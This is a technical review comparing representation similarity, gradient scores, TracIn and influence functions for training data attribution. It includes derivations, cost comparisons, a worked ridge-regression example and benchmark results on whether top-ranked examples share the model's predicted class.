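# Similarity between training examples as a cheap substitute for influence functions and gradient-based attribution

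## What similarity scores, gradient scores and influence functions measure

Training data attribution traces a trained model's behaviour back to the examples it learned from. An attribution method takes one output of a model, such as the label a classifier gives to a sentence, and scores every training example by how much it affected that output. People use the scores to find mislabelled or poisoned data, to decide what to train on, and to trace a language model's statement to a document. The methods differ enormously in how much computation they need. Some only compare the vectors that a network computes for two inputs, while the most demanding compare gradients with one entry for every parameter in the network, after multiplying them by an approximate inverse of a far larger matrix.

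Suppose a classifier labels film reviews as positive or negative, and it mistakes a sarcastic negative review ("two hours I will treasure, mostly for the nap") for a positive one. An annotator may have marked a few other sarcastic reviews in the training data as positive, or the word "treasure" may have appeared there only in sincere praise. In either case, a good attribution method would rank the training reviews that led to the mistake highest.

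### Influence as the result of retraining

The most direct test is to delete one training review, train the classifier again, and see how its confidence has moved. This is leave-one-out retraining, and it supplies the usual definition of influence. Write a training example as $z = (x, y)$, a text $x$ with its label $y$. Let $L(z, \theta)$ be the loss, a number that grows as a model with parameters $\theta$ does worse on $z$. Let $\hat\theta$ be the parameters learned from all $n$ examples, and $\hat\theta_{-z}$ the parameters learned without $z$. The influence of $z$ on a test example is then

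$$L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta_{-z}) - L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta).$$

A positive value means that removing $z$ raises the loss, so $z$ was helping. What "helping" means depends on the label in $z_{\text{test}}$. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov, 2020) uses the label that the model predicted, so removing an example with a positive score would lower the model's confidence in its prediction. For the sarcastic review, the highest-scoring examples are the reviews that pushed the classifier towards "positive". If $z_{\text{test}}$ had the correct label instead, the same reviews would count as harmful.

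Scoring a whole dataset this way takes $n$ retrainings, which nobody can afford for a large model. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought a shortcut from robust statistics into machine learning. Instead of deleting $z$, they give its loss a small extra weight $\epsilon$ and ask how the best parameters shift:

$$\hat\theta_{\epsilon,z} = \arg\min_\theta \big[\, R(\theta) + \epsilon\, L(z,\theta) \,\big],$$

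where $R(\theta)$ is the average loss over all $n$ training examples. Close to $\epsilon = 0$, a quadratic curve describes this average loss well, and a single Newton step on that curve gives the rate of change:

$$\left.\frac{d\hat\theta_{\epsilon,z}}{d\epsilon}\right|_{\epsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta).$$

Here $\nabla_\theta L$ is the gradient, the list of the loss's slopes with respect to each parameter, and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes its curvature. Deleting $z$ amounts to giving it the extra weight $\epsilon = -1/n$. Multiplying the resulting parameter change by the gradient of the test loss yields an estimate of the leave-one-out effect without any retraining:

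$$L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta_{-z}) - L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta).$$

The derivation assumes a strictly convex loss, meaning one with a single bowl-shaped minimum, and a model trained to that minimum. Koh and Liang checked the estimate under those conditions, using logistic regression on the MNIST images of handwritten digits. They took the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on one misclassified digit and retrained without each in turn. The estimated and actual changes in loss matched closely.

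Deep networks satisfy neither condition. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) reports that influence estimates for these networks match leave-one-out retraining poorly. The estimates follow a more local quantity, the proximal Bregman response function, which describes roughly how the network would change if the example were removed but the network's predictions had to stay close to their current values. The influence score is therefore itself a stand-in for retraining, and a score that takes less compute is not necessarily wrong when it disagrees with it.

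### The formulas

Representation similarity starts from the vector $h(x)$ that the network computes for an input at its last hidden layer, one step before the output. Three ways of comparing two such vectors are in common use:

$$\text{Dot} = h(x_{\text{test}})^\top h(x)$$

$$\text{L2} = -\lVert h(x_{\text{test}}) - h(x)\rVert^2$$

$$\text{Cosine} = \frac{h(x_{\text{test}})^\top h(x)}{\lVert h(x_{\text{test}})\rVert\,\lVert h(x)\rVert}$$

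The double bars denote a vector's length. If all representations had the same length, the three scores would rank training examples identically. In practice lengths vary, so under the dot product an example with a very long vector can rank high for many unrelated test cases. None of the three scores uses the label $y$, so two copies of the sarcastic review in the training set, one marked positive and one negative, would get the same score even though they push the classifier's predictions in opposite directions.

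Gradient scores do use the label. Write $g(z) = \nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$ for the loss gradient of an example at the final parameters. Then

$$\text{Grad-Dot} = g(z_{\text{test}})^\top g(z), \qquad \text{Grad-Cos} = \frac{g(z_{\text{test}})^\top g(z)}{\lVert g(z_{\text{test}})\rVert\,\lVert g(z)\rVert}.$$

One step of gradient descent on $z$, with learning rate $\eta$, moves the parameters by $-\eta\, g(z)$. This lowers the test loss by about $\eta\, g(z_{\text{test}})^\top g(z)$, which is the Grad-Dot score times $\eta$. A high score therefore means that another training step on $z$ would lower the test loss. For the weights of a linear output layer, the gradient is the representation multiplied by the residual (the gap between predicted and correct output), so Grad-Dot can be compared exactly with representation similarity.

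The effect of one step at the end of training is not the effect of the whole run. TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds up the effects over the steps in which the model trained on $z$. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Data Attribution*, give the practical version, which samples $C$ saved copies of the model (checkpoints) instead of following every step:

$$\text{TracIn}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = \sum_{c=1}^{C} \eta_c\; g_c(z_{\text{test}})^\top g_c(z),$$

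where $\eta_c$ is the learning rate at checkpoint $c$ and $g_c$ the gradient at that checkpoint's parameters. With only the last checkpoint, TracIn reduces to Grad-Dot times a constant.

The influence function inserts the inverse Hessian between the two gradients, and the relative influence function, due to Barshan and colleagues (2020), turns the result into a cosine. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations*, write them as

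$$\text{IF} = g(z_{\text{test}})^\top H^{-1} g(z), \qquad \text{RIF} = \cos\!\left(H^{-1/2} g(z_{\text{test}}),\; H^{-1/2} g(z)\right).$$

Both scores omit the factor $1/n$ because it doesn't affect the ranking. Replacing $H$ with the identity matrix turns them into Grad-Dot and Grad-Cos, so the influence function adds the curvature. Koh and Liang explain the inverse Hessian as the "resistance" of the other training points. If thousands of reviews contain the word "boring", deleting one of them changes little, because the rest hold the relevant parameters in place. A review with a rare phrase meets hardly any resistance, so its influence is larger.

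Examples that the model fits badly have large gradients, so a few outliers can rank highest for almost every test case. The relative version removes that advantage by dividing by the lengths.

People who download a finished model usually can't rerun its training, so they can't use leave-one-out retraining to measure an example's contribution to the model. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) proposes measuring the model's sensitivity to the example instead, by training the final model a little further with and without the example and comparing the outputs. The paper shows that Grad-Dot is the first-order approximation to this difference and the influence function is a second-order one.

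They then ran the further training on tabular, image and text data, averaging over 100 random seeds. Grad-Dot was at first among the closest approximations but became less accurate as the extra training went on. Influence functions that computed the inverse Hessian iteratively were more stable, but never came as close as the first-order scores at their best. On this evidence, the extra mathematics makes the approximation last longer without making it more accurate at the start. Every method did much worse on the image and text models than on the tabular ones.

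### Why the costs differ

| Score | Work per training example | Numbers to store per example | Further work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot, L2, cosine | One forward pass | The width of the last hidden layer | None |
| Grad-Dot, Grad-Cos | Forward and backward pass | One per parameter, before compression | None |
| TracIn | Forward and backward pass at each checkpoint | One per parameter and checkpoint | Saving checkpoints during training |
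| Influence function, relative version | Forward and backward pass | One per parameter, before compression | Approximating the inverse Hessian |

A forward pass runs an input through the network once, and the resulting vector can be reused for every later query. A backward pass then computes the gradient, which has $p$ entries for a model with $p$ parameters. The Hessian has $p^2$ entries. Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues (2021) calculate in *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP* that storing the Hessian would take about 12 petabytes for BERT, a 2018 language model that is small by present standards. Building and inverting it exactly takes on the order of $np^2 + p^3$ operations, where $n$ is the number of training examples.

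Koh and Liang avoid ever writing the matrix down. The product of a Hessian with a vector costs about as much as a gradient, and repeated products of that kind can approximate $H^{-1}v$ for a given vector $v$. One technique, conjugate gradients, treats the task as minimising $\tfrac12 t^\top H t - v^\top t$ over $t$. Another, LiSSA, begins with $v$ and repeats the update

$$v_j = v + (I - H_{s_j})\,v_{j-1},$$

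where $I$ is the identity matrix and $H_{s_j}$ is the Hessian of the loss on one randomly drawn training example. On MNIST, ten runs of 5,000 updates gave accurate results, fewer draws than the 55,000 images in the training set. The expensive product needs computing only once per test example. After that, each training example costs its own gradient and a dot product.

For larger models researchers approximate the Hessian itself:

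- EK-FAC treats each layer separately and splits its curvature matrix into two much smaller factors. Grosse and colleagues used it on language models of up to 52 billion parameters.
- TRAK projects every gradient onto a random set of directions, typically tens of thousands of them, and inverts a matrix of that size.
- DataInf swaps the order of averaging and inverting, which leaves only dot products between gradients. Wei and colleagues found its scores almost indistinguishable from Grad-Dot, with a cosine typically above 0.95 between the two, so the curvature seems to have largely dropped out along the way.

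Influence functions still require a gradient for every candidate training example. Grosse and colleagues reduced the computation by sharing gradient computations among dozens of queries and by first discarding most candidates using TF-IDF, a measure of shared words. Some compute-intensive pipelines therefore already include a simple similarity score, which can discard influential text worded differently from the query before its influence is computed.

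Gradients take far more storage than the vectors used for similarity search, and this alone makes them hard to use on a modern training set. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a search index over the training text of Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs. The index covers about 11 billion passages, each with a vector of 1,024 numbers compressed to 64 bytes, and takes up roughly 808 gigabytes. A single gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 gigabytes at two bytes per number, so uncompressed gradients for the same passages would fill about 176 exabytes. Projection can shrink each stored gradient to a few thousand numbers, but computing the gradients still takes 11 billion backward passes.

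### Resemblance and influence

A ranking of training examples can show either how closely each example resembles the test case in the trained model's representations, or how much the output would change if the model were trained without that example. Neither resemblance nor influence implies the other. For example, suppose the test case is a sarcastic review and the training set contains ten near-copies of it, all labeled positive. Each copy closely resembles the test case, but removing any one of them may not change the output because the other nine remain.

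Koh and Liang give an example in which similarity and influence disagree. They trained a logistic regression to tell 1s from 7s and computed influences on a test image of a 7. Pixel values are never negative, so the dot product of two images can't be negative either. A score based only on that product and the labels will therefore count every training 7 as helpful and every 1 as harmful. The full influence function marked many of the 7s as harmful. For this model, those images were so unlike the test image that training on them made it less likely to classify the test image as a 7. The example used raw pixels. A deep network's learned representations may bring members of a class closer together, so experiments are needed to show how much similarity and influence differ in practice.

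Madsen and colleagues present Steerling-8B's search index as training data attribution, but claim only that it finds similar passages. The attribution feature averages the hidden states over a passage of output, uses a small network to map the average into the index's vector space, and returns the nearest training passages by cosine similarity. They call the result "a scalable proxy for influence rather than a faithful or causal account", and say they don't estimate the effects of removing training data because the inverse Hessian is intractable. Grosse and colleagues had already approximated the inverse Hessian for models six times the size, but searched only a fraction of the training text, so the number of passages is probably a greater obstacle than the Hessian.

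Even the claim of resemblance is weaker here than usual, because the stored vectors come from a separate embedding model, and passages that are close in its space may not be close in Steerling-8B's. In a check with 1,000 passages from the index, the search returned the passage's own entry among the top ten results 96.8% of the time. This is evidence that the compressed search finds near neighbours, but not that those neighbours affected the output.

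Deng and colleagues also hold that similarity methods which ignore the model fall outside a strict definition of data attribution, though they find these methods easy to implement and useful for tasks such as spotting mislabelled data. Pezeshkpour and colleagues, who tested similarity on BERT classifiers, say in a footnote that it is not guaranteed to reflect influence. Whether it does so often enough to be useful has to be measured.

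### Yardsticks for a ranking

Leave-one-out retraining works badly as a test for large networks. Two training runs on identical data differ because of random initialisation and the order of examples, and Deng and colleagues report that this noise often hides the effect of removing one example, even after averaging over several runs. Most experiments therefore remove many examples at once.

In a **remove-and-retrain** test, the experimenter deletes the top $k$ examples of a ranking together, retrains the model, and measures how far the prediction moves. Pezeshkpour and colleagues, for instance, record the drop in the probability of the originally predicted class and compare it with the drop after deleting random examples. This tests influence directly, but only for the top $k$ examples as a group. If deleting ten near-copies together flips a prediction, that doesn't show that any one of them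 mattered on its own.

**The linear datamodeling score (LDS).** Park and colleagues proposed this test in 2023, together with TRAK. It asks whether a method can predict the results of many retrainings. The experimenter draws $m$ random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_m$ of the training data, all of the same size, and trains a model on each. For a test example, the method's prediction for a subset is the sum of its scores $\tau(z_i)$ over the examples in it. The LDS is the rank correlation $\rho$ between these sums and the actual outputs $f$:

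$$\text{LDS} = \rho\left(\{f(z_{\text{test}};\hat\theta_{S_j})\}_{j=1}^{m},\; \Big\{\sum_{z_i\in S_j}\tau(z_i)\Big\}_{j=1}^{m}\right).$$

A value of 1 means that the method puts the retrained models in exactly the right order, and 0 means no relation. Tens to hundreds of retrainings usually suffice, whatever the size of the dataset, but that is still too many for a large language model. The test adds up the scores of individual examples, which assumes that their effects add up. This assumption fails when examples duplicate or depend on each other. Because of the sum, the result also depends on the sizes of the scores, not only their order. For example, L2 distance and its square rank training examples identically but can have different LDS values.

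**Recovery of known examples.** The experimenter knows in advance which training examples should rank highest, often because they planted poisoned texts, wrong labels or sentences that state a certain fact. A weaker variant, used by Hanawa and colleagues, needs no planting and requires the top-ranked example to share the class that the model predicted for the test case. In a harder version, they randomly merge the original classes into two, so that cats and aeroplanes might share a label, and require the top-ranked example for a cat to be a cat.

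They rightly call these requirements minimal. An explanation such as "this is a cat because that is a dog" will put users off, but a similar training example from the same class may still have had no effect on the output. In fact tracing, the examples that look most relevant can differ from those that affect the output most. Deng and colleagues describe an experiment in which Park and colleagues deleted training examples chosen by TRAK or by BM25, a standard search-engine score based on shared words, and then retrained the model. Deleting TRAK's choices damaged the retrained model more than deleting BM25's choices, or even the sentences known to state the facts.

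**Agreement between rankings.** The test that takes the least compute is to score the same training examples with two methods and correlate the rankings, which requires no retraining. High agreement with an influence function would mean that a similarity score can replace it at a tiny fraction of the compute, though both methods could still be wrong in the same way. A correlation over the whole training set also depends mostly on the thousands of examples in the middle of the ranking, while a person investigating the sarcastic review will read the first ten.

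## A linear output layer, where the scores can be compared exactly

Most classifiers end in a linear layer, which multiplies the last hidden representation by a weight matrix $W$ with one row per class. A softmax then turns the resulting class scores into probabilities. If we keep the earlier layers fixed and treat only $W$ as a parameter, we can relate representation similarity to the gradient scores and the influence function in a few lines of algebra. In the simplest such model, we can also work out by hand the exact effect of removing an example.

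### The gradient of the last layer

Write $h$ for the representation of an input, $w_c$ for the row of $W$ that belongs to class $c$, and $p_c$ for the probability that the model gives to that class. Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the labelled class $y$:

$$L = -\log p_y = -w_y^\top h + \log \sum_c \exp(w_c^\top h).$$

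Its gradient with respect to $w_c$ is

$$\nabla_{w_c} L = r_c\, h, \qquad r_c = \begin{cases} p_c - 1 & \text{if } c = y \\ p_c & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The vector $r$ is the residual, the predicted probabilities minus the correct ones. The gradient for the whole matrix is $r h^\top$, which contains every entry of the residual times every entry of the representation. From this Hanawa and colleagues derive

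$$\text{Grad-Dot} = (r_{\text{test}}^\top r)\,(h_{\text{test}}^\top h), \qquad \text{Grad-Cos} = \cos(r_{\text{test}}, r)\,\cos(h_{\text{test}}, h).$$

At the last layer, Grad-Dot is the dot product of the representations times a number that depends only on the model's errors. It doesn't need a backward pass, because $r$ can be calculated from the model's output and the label.

The two copies of the sarcastic review have the same text, but one is labelled positive and the other negative. If the classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 for both the review and the test case, and the test case is assigned its predicted label, then the test case and the positive copy both have the residual $(-0.1, 0.1)$. The positive copy's multiplier is therefore 0.02. The negative copy has the residual $(0.9, -0.9)$ and a multiplier of $-0.18$. Grad-Dot thus gives the copies opposite signs and weights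 the negative one nine times as heavily, because the model fits it so badly.

Grad-Cos keeps the sign of the dot product between residuals but discards its size. With two classes, the two entries of a residual add to zero, so the cosine between two residuals is either 1 or $-1$. Grad-Cos at the last layer is then the cosine of the representations, with a minus sign if the labels differ.

With more classes, the residuals carry more information. If two examples have the same label, the cosine between their residuals can't be negative, as Hanawa and colleagues point out, because the entry for the labelled class is never positive and the other entries are never negative. The cosine is usually negative when the labels differ, but not always. Suppose that for both a cat and a dog, a model gives "fox" a probability of 0.9 and "cat" and "dog" 0.05 each. If both examples are labelled correctly, their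 residuals have a cosine of about 0.42. Training on the dog lowers the score for "fox", which helps with the cat too.

When Koh and Liang dropped the training example's residual from the influence function in their comparison of 1s and 7s, many images with almost no influence appeared to have a lot. The model already classified these images with confidence, so training on them barely changed it.

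Plain similarity also leaves out the curvature of the training loss. The influence function replaces $h_{\text{test}}^\top h$ with $h_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1} h$, which gives less weight to directions where the loss curves steeply.

### Representer points

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, use the factorised gradient to split a prediction into contributions from the training examples. They add a penalty $\lambda \lVert W\rVert^2$ to the average loss and train until the gradient is zero. At that point the gradients of the examples and of the penalty cancel:

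$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n r_i h_i^\top + 2\lambda W = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad W = \sum_{i=1}^n \alpha_i h_i^\top, \qquad \alpha_i = -\frac{r_i}{2\lambda n}.$$

Multiplying by the test representation gives the class scores:

$$W h_{\text{test}} = \sum_{i=1}^n \alpha_i\,(h_i^\top h_{\text{test}}).$$

Each class score is thus a weighted sum of dot products, where the weights are the residuals times a constant. Each training example contributes one term, which raises the score if positive and lowers it if negative. This holds however deep or non-convex the earlier layers are, because the only condition is that the gradient in $W$ is zero.

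The negative terms can expose problems in the data. Yeh and colleagues studied an animal classifier that misclassified 15 of 181 test images of antelopes, 12 of them as deer. For all 12, the same four training images were among those that most lowered the score for "antelope". Each showed an antelope with another animal, such as a zebra or an elephant, and was labeled as the other animal. A similarity search could have found these images, but it would not have shown whether they raised or lowered the score.

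The sum leaves out the test example's residual, which is part of the influence on the test *loss* and is close to zero when the model is confident. On the CIFAR-10 image dataset, Yeh and colleagues found that for over 300 of 1,000 test images, the influence function was exactly zero for every training image. Representer values remained usable. After a one-off fit of 7 seconds, they took about 0.1 seconds per test image, compared with 267 seconds for the influence function.

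For a network trained without the penalty, the method fits a new last layer that reproduces the network's own outputs. The weights $\alpha_i$ then measure the gap between the new outputs and the old ones, so the labels affect the weights only through what the original network learned from them. The animal experiment used this version.

The residual alone can be enough to find wrong labels. In another experiment, Yeh and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in a set of car and horse images and trained a penalised logistic regression on them. They then checked training images in order of the size of $\alpha_i$, without computing any similarity. This found as many wrong labels as ranking by influence, and the model trained on the corrected data was more accurate.

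### A ridge regression worked by hand

A model with a single output and squared error is small enough to check every score against the truth. Let $w$ minimise half the squared error plus half the squared weight norm,

$$\tfrac12 \sum_i (y_i - w^\top h_i)^2 + \tfrac12 \lVert w\rVert^2,$$

with three training examples, $A = (0.9, 0.1)$, $B = (3, 3)$ and $C = (1, 0)$, and a test representation of $(1, 0)$. After training, the model's predictions for $A$, $B$ and $C$ are too low by 0.8, 0.1 and 0.01. Call these shortfalls $e_i$; they are the residuals with the sign reversed.

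With this penalty, the representer weights equal the shortfalls, so $w = 0.8A + 0.1B + 0.01C = (1.03, 0.38)$. The test prediction is 1.03, made up of 0.72 from $A$, 0.30 from $B$ and 0.01 from $C$.

The Hessian is the sum of the products $h_i h_i^\top$ plus the identity matrix, which comes from the penalty:

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 11.81 & 9.09 \\ 9.09 & 10.01 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad H^{-1}h_{\text{test}} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.281 \\ -0.255 \end{pmatrix}.$$

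Under the influence-function estimate, removing example $i$ lowers the test prediction by $e_i\, h_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1} h_i$. For $B$, this is $0.1 \times (3 \times 0.281 - 3 \times 0.255)$, or about 0.008.

| Score | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 0.90 | 3.00 | 1.00 | B, C, A |
| L2 (negative squared distance) | −0.02 | −13.00 | 0.00 | C, A, B |
| Cosine | 0.994 | 0.707 | 1.000 | C, A, B |
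| Residual size × dot product | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.01 | A, B, C |
| Influence-function estimate | 0.182 | 0.008 | 0.003 | A, B, C |
| Exact fall after removal | 0.223 | 0.098 | 0.004 | A, B, C |

All three similarity scores rank the wrong example first. The dot product ranks $B$ first because $B$'s vector is long. L2 and cosine rank $C$ first because it is identical to the test input, but the model would predict almost the same value without it. $A$ should rank first because it is nearly as close to the test input and has a far larger residual.

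The row that multiplies residual size by dot product is Grad-Dot without the test example's residual, which would scale all three numbers equally. Normalising the gradients would distort this ranking. With one output, Grad-Cos equals the cosine of the representations up to sign, so it puts $C$ first. The relative influence function does the same because it also divides out the size of the residual.

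An example's contribution to a prediction can differ from the effect of removing it. $A$ contributes 0.72, but removing it lowers the prediction by only 0.223. The retrained model fits $B$ and $C$ less closely, so their residuals grow and their contributions increase. $B$'s contribution rises from 0.30 to about 0.57, and $C$'s from 0.01 to about 0.23. $C$ contributed almost nothing before only because $A$ and $B$ had already brought the model's prediction for $C$ close to its target.

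### Leverage

The influence function ranks the three examples correctly but underestimates every effect, and for $B$ it is too small by a factor of more than 12. The error comes from using the curvature of the full training set, including the example that is supposed to be gone. With squared error, a single Newton step is exact if it uses the Hessian without that example, $H - h_i h_i^\top$. A standard matrix identity then gives

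$$(H - h_i h_i^\top)^{-1} h_i = \frac{H^{-1}h_i}{1 - \ell_i}, \qquad \ell_i = h_i^\top H^{-1} h_i.$$

The number $\ell_i$ is the example's leverage, which lies between 0 and 1. If the example's target rises by 1, the model's prediction for it rises by $\ell_i$. Dividing the influence estimate by $1 - \ell_i$ gives the exact effect of removing the example.

The leverages of $A$, $B$ and $C$ are 0.185, 0.920 and 0.281. $B$ is by far the longest vector and supplies almost all the curvature in its own direction. The influence function still counts that curvature when estimating the effect of removing $B$, so it underestimates how far the parameters would move in that direction. $B$'s small residual is also misleading, because training on $B$ moved the model's prediction towards $B$'s target. The model misses that target by 0.1, but would miss it by 1.26 if trained without $B$.

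A small change to the example makes the influence function get the order of $B$ and $C$ wrong as well. If $C$'s residual were 0.03 instead of 0.01, its estimate would be 0.0084, just above $B$'s 0.0078, but removing $B$ would still move the prediction about eight times as far as removing $C$. Grad-Dot would keep the right order. In the original example, Grad-Dot also gives a ratio of 0.42 between the effects of $B$ and $A$, close to the true 0.44, while the influence function gives 0.04. Grad-Dot comes this close by luck with these numbers, but the comparison shows that including the curvature without correcting for leverage can make a score worse.

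Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, apply the same correction to logistic regression, where it is no longer exact. They trained classifiers on fixed representations of images, emails and sounds, removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples, and retrained. The ordinary influence function usually underestimated the effects of removal, while the rescaled version came close to them.

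They argue that influence functions often rank examples well despite this because the factor $1/(1-\ell_i)$ tends to be similar for most examples, and a common factor leaves the order unchanged. But the factor isn't always similar. On images of cats and dogs, the size of the error depended on how the experimenters had chosen the examples to remove, and the influence function put even the removed groups in the wrong order.

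In a model with one output, the leverages of the $n$ training examples add up to at most the number of weights $d$, so their average is at most $d/n$. With 1,000 weights and a million examples, leverage matters only for rare outliers. The cat-and-dog classifier had 2,048 weights and 9,600 images, which allows an average of about 0.21. For a dog-and-fish classifier with more weights than images, the ordinary influence function was accurate only under a strong penalty.

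Cui (2026), in *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation*, analyses linear models where $d$ and $n are of similar size, and finds that the influence of one example then depends on all the others. In simulated data, the examples whose removal moves the parameters furthest tend to lie near the decision boundary. Similarity to a test example can't explain this result, because influence is measured here by the change in the parameters, not in the prediction for a test example.

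### When similarity ranks as influence does

For a single output and squared error, the exact fall in the test prediction is

$$\frac{e_i}{1-\ell_i}\; h_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1} h_i.$$

The dot product ranks examples in the same order if $e_i/(1-\ell_i)$ is positive and about equal for all of them and $H$ is close to a multiple of the identity matrix. In a classifier, this means the candidates share a label, the model fits them about equally well, and the loss curves about equally in every direction. Cosine and L2 also need representations of about equal length.

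A two-class logistic regression with an extremely strong penalty satisfies nearly all of these conditions. Its weights are almost zero, so every probability is close to one half and every residual has nearly the same size. The penalty dominates the Hessian, which becomes nearly a multiple of the identity. Influence is then the dot product with a sign for the label, but with weights this small the model has learned almost nothing.

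In a useful classifier, similarity is most likely to work as a substitute for influence scores among ordinary, well-fitted examples of a single class. Mislabelled examples and outliers don't meet these conditions, and they are often what someone investigating a mistake is looking for.

At the last layer, restoring the information that plain similarity leaves out takes little computation. Multiplying by the residuals accounts for the label and the fit. Transforming each representation to $H^{-1/2}h$ before taking dot products accounts for the curvature, and for one output this requires only a $d \times d$ matrix. Plain similarity may be the only option for someone who has just an index of stored vectors, but anyone who also has the training labels and the model's outputs has little reason to use it as a substitute for last-layer influence.

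### Gradients through the earlier layers

Ordinary training also changes the layers before the output. In a fully connected layer, the gradient has the same form as before: an error signal $\delta$, passed back from the output, times the layer's input $a$. Grad-Dot for a network of such layers is therefore a sum over layers $k$ (ignoring bias terms):

$$\text{Grad-Dot} = \sum_k \big(\delta^{(k)\top}_{\text{test}}\, \delta^{(k)}\big)\,\big(a^{(k)\top}_{\text{test}}\, a^{(k)}\big).$$

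At the output layer, $\delta$ is the residual and $a$ is the last hidden representation. Representation similarity thus keeps only the $a$ factor of the output layer's term. Two reviews can have nearly the same last hidden representation even though the earlier layers responded to quite different words, and the gradients in those layers will then differ.

Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021), in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, define similarity by asking how far the output for one input moves when a small training step changes the output for another. If a step changes $f(x)$ by $\varepsilon$, then $f(x')$ changes by about

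$$\varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla_\theta f(x')^\top \nabla_\theta f(x)}{\lVert\nabla_\theta f(x)\rVert^2}.$$

These gradients are of the output, not the loss, so they don't depend on the label or residual. For a single linear output, the last layer contributes exactly the dot product of the two representations to the numerator. Earlier layers add the products of their activations, weighted by how strongly each affects the output for both inputs. The numerator is called the neural tangent kernel.

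Charpiat and colleagues deliberately left the labels out of their similarity measure. They had trained a network to align satellite images with building maps, using training maps that were themselves misaligned. The network reduced the median error from 18 pixels to 3.5, apparently because the errors in similar examples averaged out. Once such a network has learned what it can, the remaining residuals are mostly noise, so a score that multiplies by them is noisy too. A measure without labels is therefore better for counting how many examples the network treats as alike.

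The kernel also extends the linear analysis to deep networks. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, approximate the network near its final parameters $\theta^\star$ as

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta^\star) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta^\star)^\top(\theta - \theta^\star).$$

This is a linear model whose input is the gradient $\nabla_\theta f$ instead of the representation $h$, so the formulas for residuals, curvature and leverage still apply. Dividing by $1-\ell_i$ had little effect in their experiments, and they dropped it.

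The approximation works when retraining leaves the gradients nearly unchanged, which is true of extremely wide networks but less reliably of others. Using last-layer scores requires the stronger assumption that the representations also stay the same after an example is removed. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) lists this reliance on the final layer as the main drawback of representer points. However, Pezeshkpour and colleagues found that on BERT, influence computed over the last layer ranked examples much like influence computed over the top five layers.

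Language models depart from the simple case even at the output layer, because they predict a token (a word or part of one) at every position with the same weights. The gradients from all positions add up, so comparing a test passage with a training passage gives

$$\text{Grad-Dot} = \sum_s \sum_t (r_{\text{test},s}^\top r_t)\,(h_{\text{test},s}^\top h_t),$$

where $s$ and $t$ run over the positions in the two passages. Averaging each passage into a single vector and taking the dot product gives every pair of positions the same weight. Tokens that the model predicted with near certainty then count as much as the ones it got wrong, although their residuals are close to zero and they contribute almost nothing to the gradient.

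## Whether the top-ranked example belongs to the same class

One way to explain why a model labels a photograph "cat" is to show a similar training photograph that is also labeled "cat". Researchers can use attribution scores to choose that training example. Hanawa and colleagues compared 14 scores for this purpose, in what they describe as the first empirical study of the question. Their tests need no retraining, so they could cover many models.

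### Fourteen scores and three tests

Nine of the scores are similarities: the dot product, L2 distance and cosine, each computed on the raw input, the last hidden layer, and all hidden layers joined into one vector. The other five, which use gradients, are Grad-Dot, Grad-Cos, the influence function, the relative influence function and the Fisher kernel. The Fisher kernel is an influence function that replaces the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix, a measure of curvature built from gradients alone.

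The six datasets were handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10), questions sorted by type of answer (TREC), news headlines (AGNews) and two tables of numerical features (Vehicle and Segment). Hanawa and colleagues trained a logistic regression and at least one neural network on each. The 13 models had between 76 and 2.2 million parameters. For each model, they drew a random training set of 423 to 6,000 examples and trained the model on it. They then picked 500 test examples and scored every training example against each test example. They repeated this procedure ten times.

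The **model randomisation test** compares a score's ranking under the trained model with its ranking under the same network with random weights. If the two rankings agree, the score may not depend on what the model has learned. A score passes the **identical class test** on a test example if the top-ranked training example has the label that the model predicted for the test example. For the **identical subclass test**, the experimenters randomly merge the original classes into two and train a model to distinguish only those two. The score passes if the top-ranked example comes from the test example's original class, and only test examples that the model classifies correctly are counted. With $C$ equally common classes, a random choice passes either class test with probability $1/C$, as Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues (2024) note in *DualView*, which reuses both.

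| Score | Randomisation | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2, raw input | Failed | 0.615 | 0.644 |
| L2, last layer | Passed | 0.880 | 0.631 |
| L2, all layers | Failed | 0.848 | 0.691 |
| Cosine, raw input | Failed | 0.669 | 0.621 |
| Cosine, last layer | Passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Cosine, all layers | Failed | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Dot, raw input | Failed | 0.336 | 0.346 |
| Dot, last layer | Failed | 0.579 | 0.284 |
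| Dot, all layers | Failed | 0.630 | 0.488 |
| Influence function | Passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Relative influence function | Passed | 0.779 | 0.659 |
| Fisher kernel | Passed | 0.226 | 0.180 |
| Grad-Dot | Passed | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Grad-Cos | Passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |

Hanawa and colleagues recommend Grad-Cos as the score for explanations of this kind. It came first in both class tests, but the size of its lead depends on what counts as success in each test.

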